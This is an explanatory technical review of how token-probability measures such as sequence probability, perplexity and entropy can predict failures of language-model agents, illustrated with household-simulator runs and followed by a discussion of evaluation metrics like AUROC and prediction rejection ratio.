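# Perplexity, entropy and sequence probability as predictors of a language model agent's failure

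## What an agent's uncertainty score is and what failure it should predict

An uncertainty score for a language model agent is a number, computed from the model's own output, that should be higher when the agent is going wrong. The agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking in a cupboard, querying a database or opening a web page, until a task ends in success or failure. Most current scores come from research on models that answer a single question, where "wrong" just means that the answer is wrong. But an agent can take a wrong action and still finish the task, or take only reasonable actions and run out of time. Anyone using a score therefore has to decide first whether it should predict wrong actions or failed tasks.

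### Tokens, probabilities and the agent loop

A language model writes text in tokens, each roughly a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random one weighted by the probabilities (sampling), adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the text before it. For example, if the tokens in a four-token command had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99, the command would have a probability of about 0.68.

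That figure measures how likely the model was to write exactly those words in that context, not how likely the command is to be a good one. Researchers who use these scores hope the two are correlated, because a model that lacks the knowledge to choose will spread its probability over many continuations. But a model can also spread its probability over several good options. In a kitchen with six cabinets, any of them may be a reasonable place to start looking for a knife, so the command to try cabinet 4 can be a good one and still have a low probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, likewise notes that entropy over actions may reflect variety among equally valid choices.

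*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual way to turn such a model into an agent. At time t, the agent receives an observation o_t and picks an action a_t based on its context c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t), which is everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* added thoughts, which are free text that the model writes. They don't change the environment, but they join the context and so influence later actions. A step is one turn of this loop, ending in one action. A run is the series of steps in one attempt at a task; many papers call it a trajectory or episode.

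*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) splits each step into two calls to the model. The first prompts the model to reason about the situation. The second supplies that reasoning and requires a single line that exactly matches one of the available commands. This separates the few tokens that make up the action from the much longer reasoning before them. A score computed from the action tokens alone is an action-level uncertainty.

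### Two attempts to clean a knife

A task that Yao and colleagues print in full shows how loosely a run and its individual steps can be connected. The task comes from a text-based household simulator that *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced. The agent is in a kitchen with six cabinets, three drawers, three countertops, a sink and various appliances, and is told to put a clean knife on a countertop. It types commands and reads short descriptions of what happens.

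In the successful run, the agent first writes a plan to find a knife, clean it at the sink and put it down. It then visits all six cabinets and all three drawers. Six of these nine are closed, and the agent leaves them unopened. A strict judge would mark those six visits as mistakes, since a knife could have been inside. The agent still finds a knife at the eleventh place it tries and finishes the task with its sixteenth command.

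The failed run takes place in the same kitchen, with a version of the agent that writes no thoughts. It starts better, picking up the knife within three commands, where the other agent needed twelve. Then it goes to a countertop and tries to clean the knife "with sinkbasin 1", though it is nowhere near the sink. The simulator replies "Nothing happens," its standard response to a failed command. The agent still holds the knife and could complete the task with four correct commands. Instead, it tries to pick up another knife, then the one it is already holding, then tries again to clean it from the countertop, and it repeats this cycle of six commands until the printed record ends.

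The run that began with ten fruitless visits succeeded, while the run that got the knife almost at once failed because the agent never recovered from an error that one trip to the sink would have fixed. A run can also fail without any bad step. Piatrashyn and colleagues count a run as failed if it has not reached its goal within 50 steps. According to Yao and colleagues, some of these household tasks have more than 50 locations and take even an expert program more than 50 steps. If the knife were in the last container, an agent that opened them one by one would fail only because it ran out of steps.

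This also happens outside kitchen tasks. Yao and colleagues had their agent answer questions by searching Wikipedia, then read a random sample of 50 runs marked correct and 50 marked incorrect. Of the correct runs, 6% contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. Of the incorrect runs, they traced 47% to reasoning errors, which included getting stuck in repetition. In another 23% the search had returned nothing useful, and in 29% the answer was right but did not match the reference wording. Low uncertainty scores on that last group would have been appropriate, but they would have counted as missed failures because the runs were marked incorrect.

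### Wrong action, failing run, failed run

An uncertainty score can therefore be used to predict whether the agent's proposed action is wrong, whether its current run will fail, or whether a finished run has failed. These three targets differ in what information is available and in how anyone can still respond.

Whether an action counts as wrong depends on the labelling rule. The household simulator doesn't grade individual steps, so Piatrashyn and colleagues had another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, grade them. They instructed it to count a search of a plausible place as right even if the search found nothing, and a pointless repeat as wrong. Lin and colleagues discuss a different rule, under which a step is right if and only if success is still possible after it. Under that rule, the attempt to clean the knife at the countertop was right, and so was every turn of the loop that followed,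 until fewer than four commands remained before the step limit. A run then succeeds if and only if all its steps are right, but nobody can observe the labels while the agent is working.

A forecast of failure is made during the run, from a partial history. In the failed run, a good forecaster would have put the risk low after the third command, when the agent already had the knife. After the second identical trip round the kitchen, the forecaster should have put the risk high, even though each of those commands looks ordinary on its own. A verdict on the finished run is based on the whole history, including every error message. It comes too late to prevent anything the agent has already done, but the answer can still be withheld or the run restarted.

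Multiplying the success probabilities of an agent's steps gives the success probability of the whole run if the steps succeed independently and no mistake can be repaired. Under those assumptions, if every step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of a faultless run is about 90% after 10 steps, 61% after 50 and 37% after 100. Agents often violate both assumptions. In the knife runs, for example, mistakes could be repaired. Lin and colleagues use a small example to show how multiplication fails without independence. Two steps each succeed with probability one half, so multiplication gives one quarter for the pair. If both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the true probability is one half. If one needs heads and the other tails, it is zero. The product is wrong in both cases even though the step probabilities are exactly right. In real household runs by two models, Lin and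 colleagues found that steps tended to succeed or fail together, and that beyond the first few steps the product of the step success rates understated the share of runs still free of error.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines uncertainty separately for a single turn and for a whole run, and says that run-level uncertainty should be lower, on average, for runs that earn a higher reward. Its formula for a run adds up the uncertainty of the initial request, every action and every observation the agent receives. In practice, most scores cover only the actions. But a run can also fail because of what the agent observes, such as the contents of a fridge, and how confidently the model writes the command to open the fridge has little to do with what is inside.

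### Where the number comes from

There are three kinds of uncertainty score. The first combines the token probabilities of the agent's single output into one number, such as sequence probability, perplexity or mean token entropy. The second measures how much several outputs disagree when the model generates them for the same situation. For example, five different commands from five attempts suggest more doubt than the same command five times. The third is stated confidence, the number the model writes when asked how sure it is.

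Oh and colleagues compare the families on access, computation and theory. Token probabilities require no extra generation and have a basis in information theory, but the model's provider must release them. Sampling needs only text, but it requires several generations instead of one at every step the agent takes. Stated confidence also needs only text and adds almost no computation, but no theory explains why it should be accurate. Access to token probabilities depends on the model. Oh and colleagues write that most of the frontier models central to demanding agent benchmarks do not consistently provide them. Piatrashyn and colleagues, who worked mainly with openly released models of 70 billion parameters or more, found that providers do expose them for most models of that size.

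### What to do with a high score

The simplest way to use an uncertainty score is to set a threshold. In the system Piatrashyn and colleagues built, a small model proposes each action. If its uncertainty exceeds the threshold, the system discards the proposal, and a larger, more expensive model reasons from scratch and acts instead. This is called deferral, and an agent can also defer to a person.

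Other responses suit other kinds of doubt. Oh and colleagues describe a flight-booking agent that has to choose between completing a reservation and asking about dates, budget or layovers. Only the customer can resolve an ambiguous request, so switching to a larger model would not help. Retrying makes sense when a failed attempt has no lasting effects. Shridhar and colleagues had their original household agent generate alternative commands after each failure, because an agent that always picks its most probable command and learns nothing from the reply tends to repeat the same mistake. An uncertainty score could trigger the same search before the agent acts, instead of after it fails. Sometimes it is best for the agent to stop before it spends more money or does more damage.

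Which intervention is worthwhile, if any, depends on more than the probability of failure. Lin and colleagues note that opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong recipient may not be. Following earlier work, they argue that the decision should depend on the expected benefit of intervening at a given moment minus the expected benefit of letting the agent carry on. In the kitchen, a doubtful choice of cabinet risks only one of the fifty steps, so paying for a larger model to choose better would help little. In the failed run, telling the agent at the fifth command to go to the sink would probably have prevented the failure. A score that rose only at the fortieth command would have correctly identified the failure but left little time to prevent it.

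### The test environments

Five sets of tasks recur in the experiments, and each brings its own definition of failure.

ALFWorld is the household simulator from the knife example. Its six types of task include heating an object and putting it somewhere, and examining an object under a lamp. The agent has only a few commands to choose from. For example, the prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) allows ten, including "go to", "take", "open" and "clean". Actions are therefore short and similar in form, which makes their token probabilities easier to compare than those of free text. A run fails if the agent does not reach the goal within the step limit.

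MiniGrid is a family of small worlds made of square cells. In the version Piatrashyn and colleagues chose, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, again within 50 steps. They showed the agent the whole grid because most of the models they tried could hardly solve the task with a restricted view.

The Berkeley function-calling tasks give a model a request and a list of software functions, and check whether it calls the right function with the right arguments. When a task needs only one call, that step is the whole run, so a wrong action is also a failed run.

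*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) tests agents on customer service. Another language model plays the customer, who can also use tools and change the shared situation, as when a telephone company's agent has to talk someone through a repair. In the other two domains, retail and airlines, a run passes only if the agent leaves the database in the correct state and tells the customer everything the task requires (*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, 2026). Some errors in these conversations start with the customer, whose words are not covered by the agent's token probabilities.

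OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark consists of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. An agent may search many pages before it replies. The benchmark grades only the final answer, so it provides a label for the whole run but not for individual steps.

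## Sequence probability, perplexity and entropy defined and told apart

Scores based on token probabilities reduce those probabilities to one number in different ways, and the choice of method alone can change which of two actions looks riskier.

### From one token to a whole action

Let x be the context the agent acts on, including any reasoning it has just written, and let y_1, …, y_L be the L tokens of its action. In these symbols, the probability of the whole action is the product:

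p(y | x) = p(y_1 | x) × p(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × p(y_L | x, y_1, …, y_{L−1})

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) derives uncertainty measures from this product for single tokens and whole sequences. The paper covers machine translation and speech recognition, but papers on agents also cite it for these measures.

For a single token there are two natural measures. One is the negative logarithm of the probability of the token the model wrote, s_i = −log p(y_i | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}). With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 1 scores 0, a token with probability 0.5 scores 0.69, and a token with probability 0.05 scores 3.0. The other measure is the entropy of the distribution from which the token came:

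H_i = −Σ_v p(v | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1}) log p(v | x, y_1, …, y_{i−1})

Here v runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is the average value s_i would have if the model drew a token at random from its own distribution. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely.

According to Malinin and Gales, entropy relates to the chance of an error at a given position, while the negative log-probability relates to the chance that the particular token there is an error. In their speech recognition tests, the negative log-probability was slightly better at identifying wrongly transcribed words.

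Three scores for a whole action follow directly:

- Sequence probability (SP) is the sum of the s_i. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, SP equals −log p(y | x).
- Perplexity (PPL) is exp(SP / L), the exponential of the average s_i. A model that hesitated evenly between k tokens at every position would have a perplexity of k, and a perplexity of 1 means complete certainty. Many papers leave out the exponential and use the average itself, which puts any set of actions in the same order.
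- Mean token entropy (MTE) is the average of the H_i.

Sequence probability and perplexity need only one probability per token. Exact entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, which in current models means well over a hundred thousand numbers. An interface that returns probabilities for only the few most likely tokens therefore allows only an approximation of entropy.

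### Two actions compared

Suppose that action A has four tokens with probabilities 0.6, 1, 1 and 1, so only the first token is uncertain. Action B has ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each. The model is almost equally likely to write either action, with a probability of 0.6 for A and 0.95^10 ≈ 0.599 for B.

Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is distributed. For A, the remaining 0.4 could all lie on one alternative token or be spread evenly over eight alternatives at 0.05 each. For B, we assume the remaining 0.05 lies on a single alternative each time.

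| Score | A, one alternative | A, eight alternatives | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.513 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.051 |
| Perplexity | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.168 | 0.376 | 0.199 |
| Highest negative log-probability of any token | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0.051 |

SP scores the two actions almost equally. The average makes A two and a half times as uncertain as B, because the two totals are similar but B's is divided among many more tokens. MTE makes B more uncertain than A if A had one strong competitor, but makes A far more uncertain than B if A had eight weak ones. An agent that deferred its more uncertain action to a larger model would therefore defer a different action depending on which score it used.

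Unlike SP and perplexity, MTE depends on how the alternatives to the chosen token divide the remaining probability. In the example, MTE more than doubles when the remaining 0.4 is spread over eight alternatives instead of one, while SP and perplexity don't change. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026) write in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* that MTE can capture doubt that SP and perplexity miss when the chosen token has a high probability but substantial probability remains on the alternatives. However, SP and perplexity already reflect the total left to the alternatives, because it is always one minus the probability of the chosen token.

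That extra sensitivity backfires when the alternatives are equally good, as with the kitchen cabinets: the higher entropy is then a false alarm.

The last row of the table is the maximum-token score, which Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) call MAX in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. It is the score of the action's least probable token, and it rates A as ten times as uncertain as B. Using the lowest token probability instead ranks actions the same way, except that a lower value means more uncertainty. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), a study of monitoring models through their token probabilities, includes that version among its baselines, along with the highest token entropy and the sum of all token entropies. Any maximum depends on only one position, so an action with one uncertain token gets the same score as an action with five equally uncertain tokens.

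### What length does to a score

SP, the summed negative log-probability of an action's tokens, can only grow as the action gets longer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each have an SP of 1.03, twice that of ten such tokens, even though the model is equally sure of every token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, note that the negative log-probability of a sentence tends to grow in proportion to its length, so long sentences look uncertain simply because they are long.

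Dividing by length removes this growth, but it lets tokens predicted with certainty dilute the uncertainty of the others. Suppose action A ends with ten more tokens, such as a long order number, that the model copies from the conversation with probability 1. SP and the maximum both stay at 0.511. The average falls from 0.128 to 0.036, below B's 0.051, even though the uncertain decision in A hasn't changed.

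This dilution is likely in agent actions because the first few tokens of an action determine much of the rest. Once a model has started to write a function's name, the rest of the name is nearly forced, and so are the brackets and quotation marks. Ye and colleagues found that in function calls by small and medium-sized models, usually fewer than five tokens had significant uncertainty. Dividing by length matters much less for the household simulator's short commands.

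Kuhn and colleagues argue that dividing by length amounts to assuming that expected uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Sometimes that is roughly true. But if every argument in a function call is another chance to make a mistake, a call with six arguments is riskier than a call with one, and its SP should be higher. Long outputs may also fail more often for unrelated reasons, which can make a score that rises with length look better than it is.

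Another remedy keeps every token but weights them unequally. In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model that answers a question about mass and volume with "density of an object". Only "density" carries the answer, but a filler word such as "of" can contribute most of the uncertainty. They measure a token's relevance by deleting it and using a second model to score how much the sentence's meaning changes. They then weight each token's negative log-probability in proportion to its relevance.

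One study found that, on a set of questions about short texts, tokens with little bearing on the meaning made up most of the total uncertainty. But reweighting the tokens hardly improved the detection of wrong answers. Averaged over four chat models and two sets of questions, the chance that a wrong answer had a higher uncertainty score than a right one rose from 0.675 to 0.678. Most of the gain from the study's full method came from comparing several answers with each other.

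### From one output to several

The scores so far describe the action the model wrote. Predictive entropy describes the whole range of actions that it might have written in the same situation:

H = −Σ_y p(y | x) log p(y | x)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and their number grows exponentially with length, so nobody can calculate it directly. The usual solution is to sample N outputs from the model and average their SP values. If action A had a single alternative, and the rest of that alternative was also certain, each sample would have a 60% chance of an SP of 0.511 and a 40% chance of an SP of 0.916. The average over many samples would approach the true entropy, 0.673, but ten samples with eight at 0.511 and two at 0.916 would average 0.592. Real outputs are harder to average because rare outputs have very large negative log-probabilities, which dominate the result according to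 Kuhn and colleagues.

Malinin and Gales derive two ways to estimate this entropy per token. One averages the negative log-probabilities of the tokens in each sample. The other averages the entropies at each token position, using the chain rule of entropy, which builds a sequence's entropy from the entropies at its successive positions. With unlimited samples, both give the same answer. With a single output, the first is the logarithm of perplexity and the second is mean token entropy, so perplexity and mean token entropy are both rough estimates of the same quantity.

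Malinin and Gales tested how well average negative log-probability and average entropy picked out bad translations and speech transcripts, on a scale where 100% is a perfect ordering and 0% is useless. For English to German translation, negative log-probability scored 45.8% and entropy 28.1%. For clear English speech, which has only one correct transcript, the gap was much smaller, at 65.9% against 61.2%. They explain that entropy also reflects words the model didn't write. In translation, where many wordings are acceptable, most of that information is irrelevant to whether the chosen wording is good. An agent with many acceptable next moves might be expected to show a similar gap, but on the steps of one household agent, average entropy (MTE) scored slightly higher.

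### Why one greedy output may be enough

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, argue that scoring a single output has its own justification and is more than a shortcut to predictive entropy. They start from scoring rules, which assign a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −log p(y), where y is the outcome. If the outcomes come from the model's own distribution, the expected penalty is the predictive entropy.

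A simpler rule gives a penalty of 0 if the outcome is the model's most likely output, y*, and 1 otherwise. The expected penalty is then 1 − p(y*), which ranks cases in the same order as −log p(y*), the SP of y*. This requires no sampling. Finding y* would mean searching all possible outputs, so Aichberger and colleagues approximate it with the output of greedy decoding and call the resulting score G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood.

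The approximation can fail because greedy decoding can miss the most likely output. Suppose a model gives one possible first token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. Ten continuations are equally likely after the more likely token, and only one is possible after the other. Greedy decoding picks the more likely token and produces an output with probability 0.06, although an output with probability 0.4 was available. G-NLL is then 2.81, while the negative log-likelihood of the most likely output is 0.92.

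How the agent picks its tokens affects what SP measures. The SP of a greedy action estimates how concentrated the model's distribution is. If the agent samples its actions, SP depends partly on chance: in the same situation, one attempt at action A scores 0.511, and another that happens to sample the alternative scores 0.916.

Both rules use only the model's own distribution, so neither measures whether the most likely output is correct. Malinin and Gales gave French sentences to a system trained to translate English into German, and it often copied the French into its output with high confidence. When they used the average negative log-probability to tell the French sentences from normal English ones, the AUROC (the chance of ranking a random French sentence as more uncertain than a random English one) was only 18.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

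Disagreement between models worked better. Malinin and Gales trained ten copies of the translator from different random starting points, and a measure of how far the copies disagreed reached about 71% on the same task. Comparing several models can separate doubt inherent in the task, such as which cabinet holds the knife, from doubt due to a lack of knowledge. Agents normally run on one model, whose token probabilities mix the two kinds of doubt and do not show when the model is confidently wrong.

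### Different words for the same action

"Computer" and "PC" can be the same answer, but a language model has to divide its probability between them. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) gave the problem that name because different strings for one concept compete for a limited amount of probability. In function calls, the competing strings may differ only in argument order or the type of quotation mark.

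*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the competition is harmless in multiple-choice questions if the total probability on strings outside the listed choices is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. Adding that probability to either choice then cannot change which one wins. For example, if a model gives 0.6 to going to the sink, 0.3 to going to a cabinet and 0.1 to other strings, the sink wins however the 0.1 is assigned, because 0.1 is less than the gap of 0.3.

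That protects the choice but not the uncertainty score. If all the other strings were also ways to ask for the sink, the action would have a probability of 0.7 and an SP of 0.36, whereas the string the agent wrote has an SP of 0.51. A threshold between these two values would send the step to a larger model only because of its wording.

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. Their method has three steps:

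1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers that mean the same. A smaller language model checks whether each answer implies the other in the context of the question, and two answers go into one group only if the implication holds in both directions.
3. Add up the probabilities within each group, and calculate the entropy over the groups.

The researchers illustrate semantic entropy with the capital of France. If a model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "Rome" and 0.1 to "London", ordinary and semantic entropy are both 0.94, because each answer has a different meaning. If the 0.4 is on "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy is 0.33, because the two correct answers are grouped and have a combined probability of 0.9. The researchers also labelled 300 pairs of answers by hand, and the automatic grouping matched their labels more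 than 90% of the time.

A variant called discrete semantic entropy uses counts of samples instead of token probabilities. If seven of ten samples fall into one group and three into another, the entropy is that of a 0.7 to 0.3 split, or 0.61. For actions, the main difficulty is deciding which ones count as the same. Ye and colleagues had to replace the implication test with a comparison of the calls' structure.

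Grouping removes only differences in wording. "Go to cabinet 4" and "go to cabinet 5" are different actions, so they stay in separate groups even if both are equally good. Semantic entropy would be zero if action A's eight alternatives were spellings of the same command, but 1.50, the same as ordinary predictive entropy, if they named eight other cabinets.

### Entropy over the legal actions

An agent often has a complete list of the actions it may take, unlike a model answering open questions. We can then measure entropy over that list instead of over the text. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* for the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, where the agent has 17 legal actions because it can call one of 16 tools or reply to the customer.

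They obtained the 17 probabilities from the model directly, without sampling. The next-token distribution gives the probability that the model will start a tool call. The probabilities of the tool names then divide this amount between the 16 tools, and whatever is left belongs to the reply. With π_j as the probability of action j, the score is

H(π) = −Σ_j π_j log π_j

Entropy over the 17 possible actions is at most log 17, or about 2.83 nats. All the ways of phrasing a reply count as one action, so wording doesn't affect this entropy. Xu and colleagues also wanted to avoid three distortions of token entropy: it is high in free-form reasoning, very low in fixed formatting, and low when the model copies arguments from the conversation.

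The score then leaves out the arguments. An agent that is sure it should change an order, but undecided between two order numbers, has an entropy of zero. One could list every complete command and score each of them, but Piatrashyn and colleagues warn that this can take a prohibitive amount of computation when many actions are available. The exact-match rule in their agent's prompt avoids most of the wording problem with less computation.

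In practice the entropy is often so close to zero that it can hardly fall further. Xu and colleagues measured it at one point in each of 53 tasks, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the tools worked normally, the median was about 0.005 nats. If only two actions were possible, one of them would have a probability above 99.9% at that entropy. In 31 of the 53 tasks the entropy was below 0.01 nats.

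Xu and colleagues then replaced a single tool result and measured the next decision again. A false order status caused the largest increases in entropy, from under 0.01 to over 0.5 in two cases. A false payment identifier had almost no effect in the tasks that started below 0.01. They also replaced the order details with an error message. In the 22 tasks where the model had been somewhat uncertain beforehand, entropy fell below 0.01 in 15, and the most likely action changed in 15. The model's greater certainty after the tool failed could reflect a sensible decision to retry or a confident mistake. Entropy doesn't distinguish between the two because it depends only on how concentrated the probabilities are, so they also recorded the most likely action.

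### Names that mislead

Papers use the same names for different formulas. The most obvious example is "sequence probability", which Piatrashyn and colleagues use for the negative log-probability, so a high value means that the sequence was improbable. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of how different sources of uncertainty affect these scores, uses the name in the same way. Farzaneh and Simeone do too, but point out that it is inexact.

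"Maximum sequence probability" has two definitions. *LM-Polygraph* (2023) defines it as one minus the probability of the output. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability of the most likely output. When applied to the same outputs, the two measures rank them in the same order but give different values. For action A, the values are 0.4 and 0.511.

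*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) and *Entropy Sentinel* use "perplexity" in the conventional sense, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Piatrashyn and colleagues, Farzaneh and Simeone, and *Why Don't You Know?* use the word for the average itself, which is strictly the logarithm of perplexity. Ye and colleagues call that average AVG.

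Leaving out the exponential doesn't change how single actions rank, but it does change the threshold. On one set of questions, Farzaneh and Simeone had their agent defer to a larger model whenever "perplexity", computed without the exponential, exceeded 0.318. The equivalent threshold for conventional perplexity is 1.37. Conventional perplexity is never below 1, so an agent that used it with the 0.318 threshold would defer at every step.

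Averaging perplexity over the steps of a run can rank runs differently from averaging log-perplexity. For example, if one run has two steps with log-perplexities of 0 and 2, and another has two steps at 1.1, the second run has the higher average log-perplexity, 1.1 against 1.0. But the first run has the higher average perplexity, about 4.2 against 3.0, because the exponential gives extra weight to the worst step.

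"Predictive entropy" has at least three meanings. Kuhn and colleagues, like Aichberger and colleagues, use it for the entropy over whole outputs, which is also its meaning here. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of how models learn to reason, uses it for the entropy of the next-token distribution, which becomes MTE when averaged over an output. Duan and colleagues use it for the summed negative log-probability of one sentence, which is SP.

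Papers that use the first meaning may still calculate it differently. Ye and colleagues divide each sample's negative log-probability by the sample's length before averaging, while Aichberger and colleagues define it without that division. The abbreviation "SE" is also ambiguous. It usually stands for semantic entropy, but in *Entropy Sentinel* it stands for Shannon entropy, the entropy of a single token's distribution.

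## How to score a measure's ability to tell right actions from wrong ones

Sequence probability, perplexity and entropy can rank the same two actions differently. To find out which ranking is better, researchers take actions that a person, a program or another model has labelled right or wrong and compare the labels with the scores. They can test for discrimination, which means that failures tend to get higher uncertainty scores than successes, and for calibration, which means that a stated probability matches how often the event happens.

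To see how the usual measures work, suppose three actions failed, with uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three succeeded, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

### Comparing pairs: AUROC

Pairing each failure with each success gives nine pairs. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three successes, the failure at 0.6 scores higher than two, and the failure at 0.2 scores higher than one. The order is right in six of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 6/9, or 0.67. A tie would count as half a correct pair. An AUROC of 1 means every failure scores above every success, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means successes tend to score higher than failures.

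AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". For every threshold, this curve plots the share of failures above the threshold against the share of successes above it. For example, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three failures and one of the three successes. The area under the curve equals the share of correctly ordered pairs.

Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it can compare scores on different scales. But it also covers thresholds that nobody would use. If an agent can defer only one step in ten, it doesn't matter how the score orders the other nine.

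### Rejecting the most uncertain cases

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how much accuracy improves when we discard the most uncertain cases. In the example, we first discard the action at 0.9, which is a failure, so three of the remaining five actions are right. We then discard the action at 0.7, which is a success, so two of the remaining four are right. With a perfect measure, we would discard the three failures first, while discarding at random would leave the average accuracy at 0.5.

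| Actions rejected | Accuracy of the rest, by score | Accuracy of the rest, perfect order | Accuracy of the rest, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 (17%) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 2 (33%) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 (50%) | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

PRR is the area between the score's curve and the random curve, divided by the area between the perfect curve and the random curve. If we join the points with straight lines (the trapezoid rule), these areas are 0.031 and 0.100, so the PRR is about 0.31. A perfect score has a PRR of 1 and random rejection has a PRR of 0. A negative PRR means rejecting by the score is worse than rejecting at random.

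PRR values are comparable only if they are calculated up to the same rejection rate. Piatrashyn and colleagues stop at 50% rejection because accuracy can look artificially high when few cases remain. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) continues to 100% and counts the empty set at the end as perfect. Under that rule, the trapezoids for the six actions give a PRR of 0.41 instead of 0.31, largely because the last action left happens to be a success.

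Malinin and Gales used a different curve, in which they replaced the rejected predictions with correct ones and measured the error of the whole set, as if the system deferred to an expert who is never wrong. When every case is either right or wrong, the PRR of that curve over the full range is always 2 × AUROC − 1, which is 0.33 here. It therefore adds information beyond AUROC only when quality is a matter of degree, as with translations. The version that stops at 50% differs from AUROC even for right-or-wrong labels, because the order of the cases that are never rejected has no effect on it.

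AUROC and PRR can therefore rank measures differently. On a mixture of function calls, Ye and colleagues found that a version of semantic entropy had a lower AUROC than greedy sequence probability (0.74 against 0.76) but a higher PRR up to 30% rejection (0.43 against 0.40).

A risk-coverage curve presents the same information by plotting risk, the error rate among the cases the system acts on, against coverage, the share of cases it acts on. For the six actions, risk falls from 50% at full coverage to 33% at half coverage. Some papers report the area under this curve, rescaled so that a perfect score gets 0 and a random one gets 1. With the same conventions, this rescaled area is one minus the PRR over the full range.

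The curve itself is often more useful than its area because it shows how much accuracy rises when the agent refuses a given share of calls, which AUROC doesn't show. Ye and colleagues tested a variant of greedy sequence probability that skips tokens required only by the syntax. Its AUROC was 0.78 both on simple requests and on harder ones that needed several calls and came with unnecessary functions. Refusing the most uncertain 30% of calls raised accuracy from just under 92% to 96% on the simple requests, and from 79% to 86% on the harder ones. The harder requests gained more because they had more errors to remove. On the simple requests, roughly 25 of every 30 refused calls would have been right.

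### When failures are rare

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that get flagged. Unlike recall, precision depends on how common failures are. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with 20 cases and a classifier that flags 60% of the positives and 40% of the negatives. The classifier's precision is 0.6 when ten of the cases are positive but 0.33 when only five are, even though it flags the same share of each group.

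The effect is larger for an agent that rarely fails. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong steps and 10% of right ones. If half of all steps are wrong, 89% of the flags are correct. If 1% are wrong, then in 10,000 steps the threshold flags 80 wrong ones and 990 right ones, so only 7.5% of the flags are correct. The agent would call the larger model more than 13 times for each error it caught. Both cases correspond to the same point on the ROC curve.

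A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. It is usually summarized by average precision, the mean of the precision values at each failure in the ranking. For the six actions, the precision is 1 at the first failure, 2/3 at the second and 3/5 at the third, for an average of 0.76. A random score's average precision would be about equal to the failure rate, which is 0.5 here. If there were ten successes instead of one at each of the scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the AUROC would still be 0.67, but average precision would fall to 0.43 and the failure rate to 0.09.

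The trapezoid rule is unsafe for this curve because it can greatly overstate the area. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, a useless score that is the same for every case gets an area of (1 + error rate)/2 under this rule. With 1% failures, that is 0.505 instead of the correct 0.01.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common advice to prefer precision-recall curves whenever one class is rare. It proves that swapping two neighbouring cases that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the area under the precision-recall curve more near the top. In the example, putting the failure at 0.6 above the success at 0.7 raises AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, and so does putting the failure at 0.2 above the success at 0.3. Average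 precision rises from 0.76 to 0.87 with the first swap, but only to 0.81 with the second.

On this argument, the choice of metric should depend on how the agent will use the score. If the agent can defer only a few steps, the top of the ranking matters most and average precision is sensible. If a missed failure could be irreversible, such as a mistaken money transfer, the worst mistakes are failures with low uncertainty, which average precision weights least. McDermott and colleagues also show that the precision-recall area can favour improvements in groups where positives are common. In a test set of easy and hard tasks, a score could therefore do well mainly by ordering steps correctly within the hard tasks, where failures are common.

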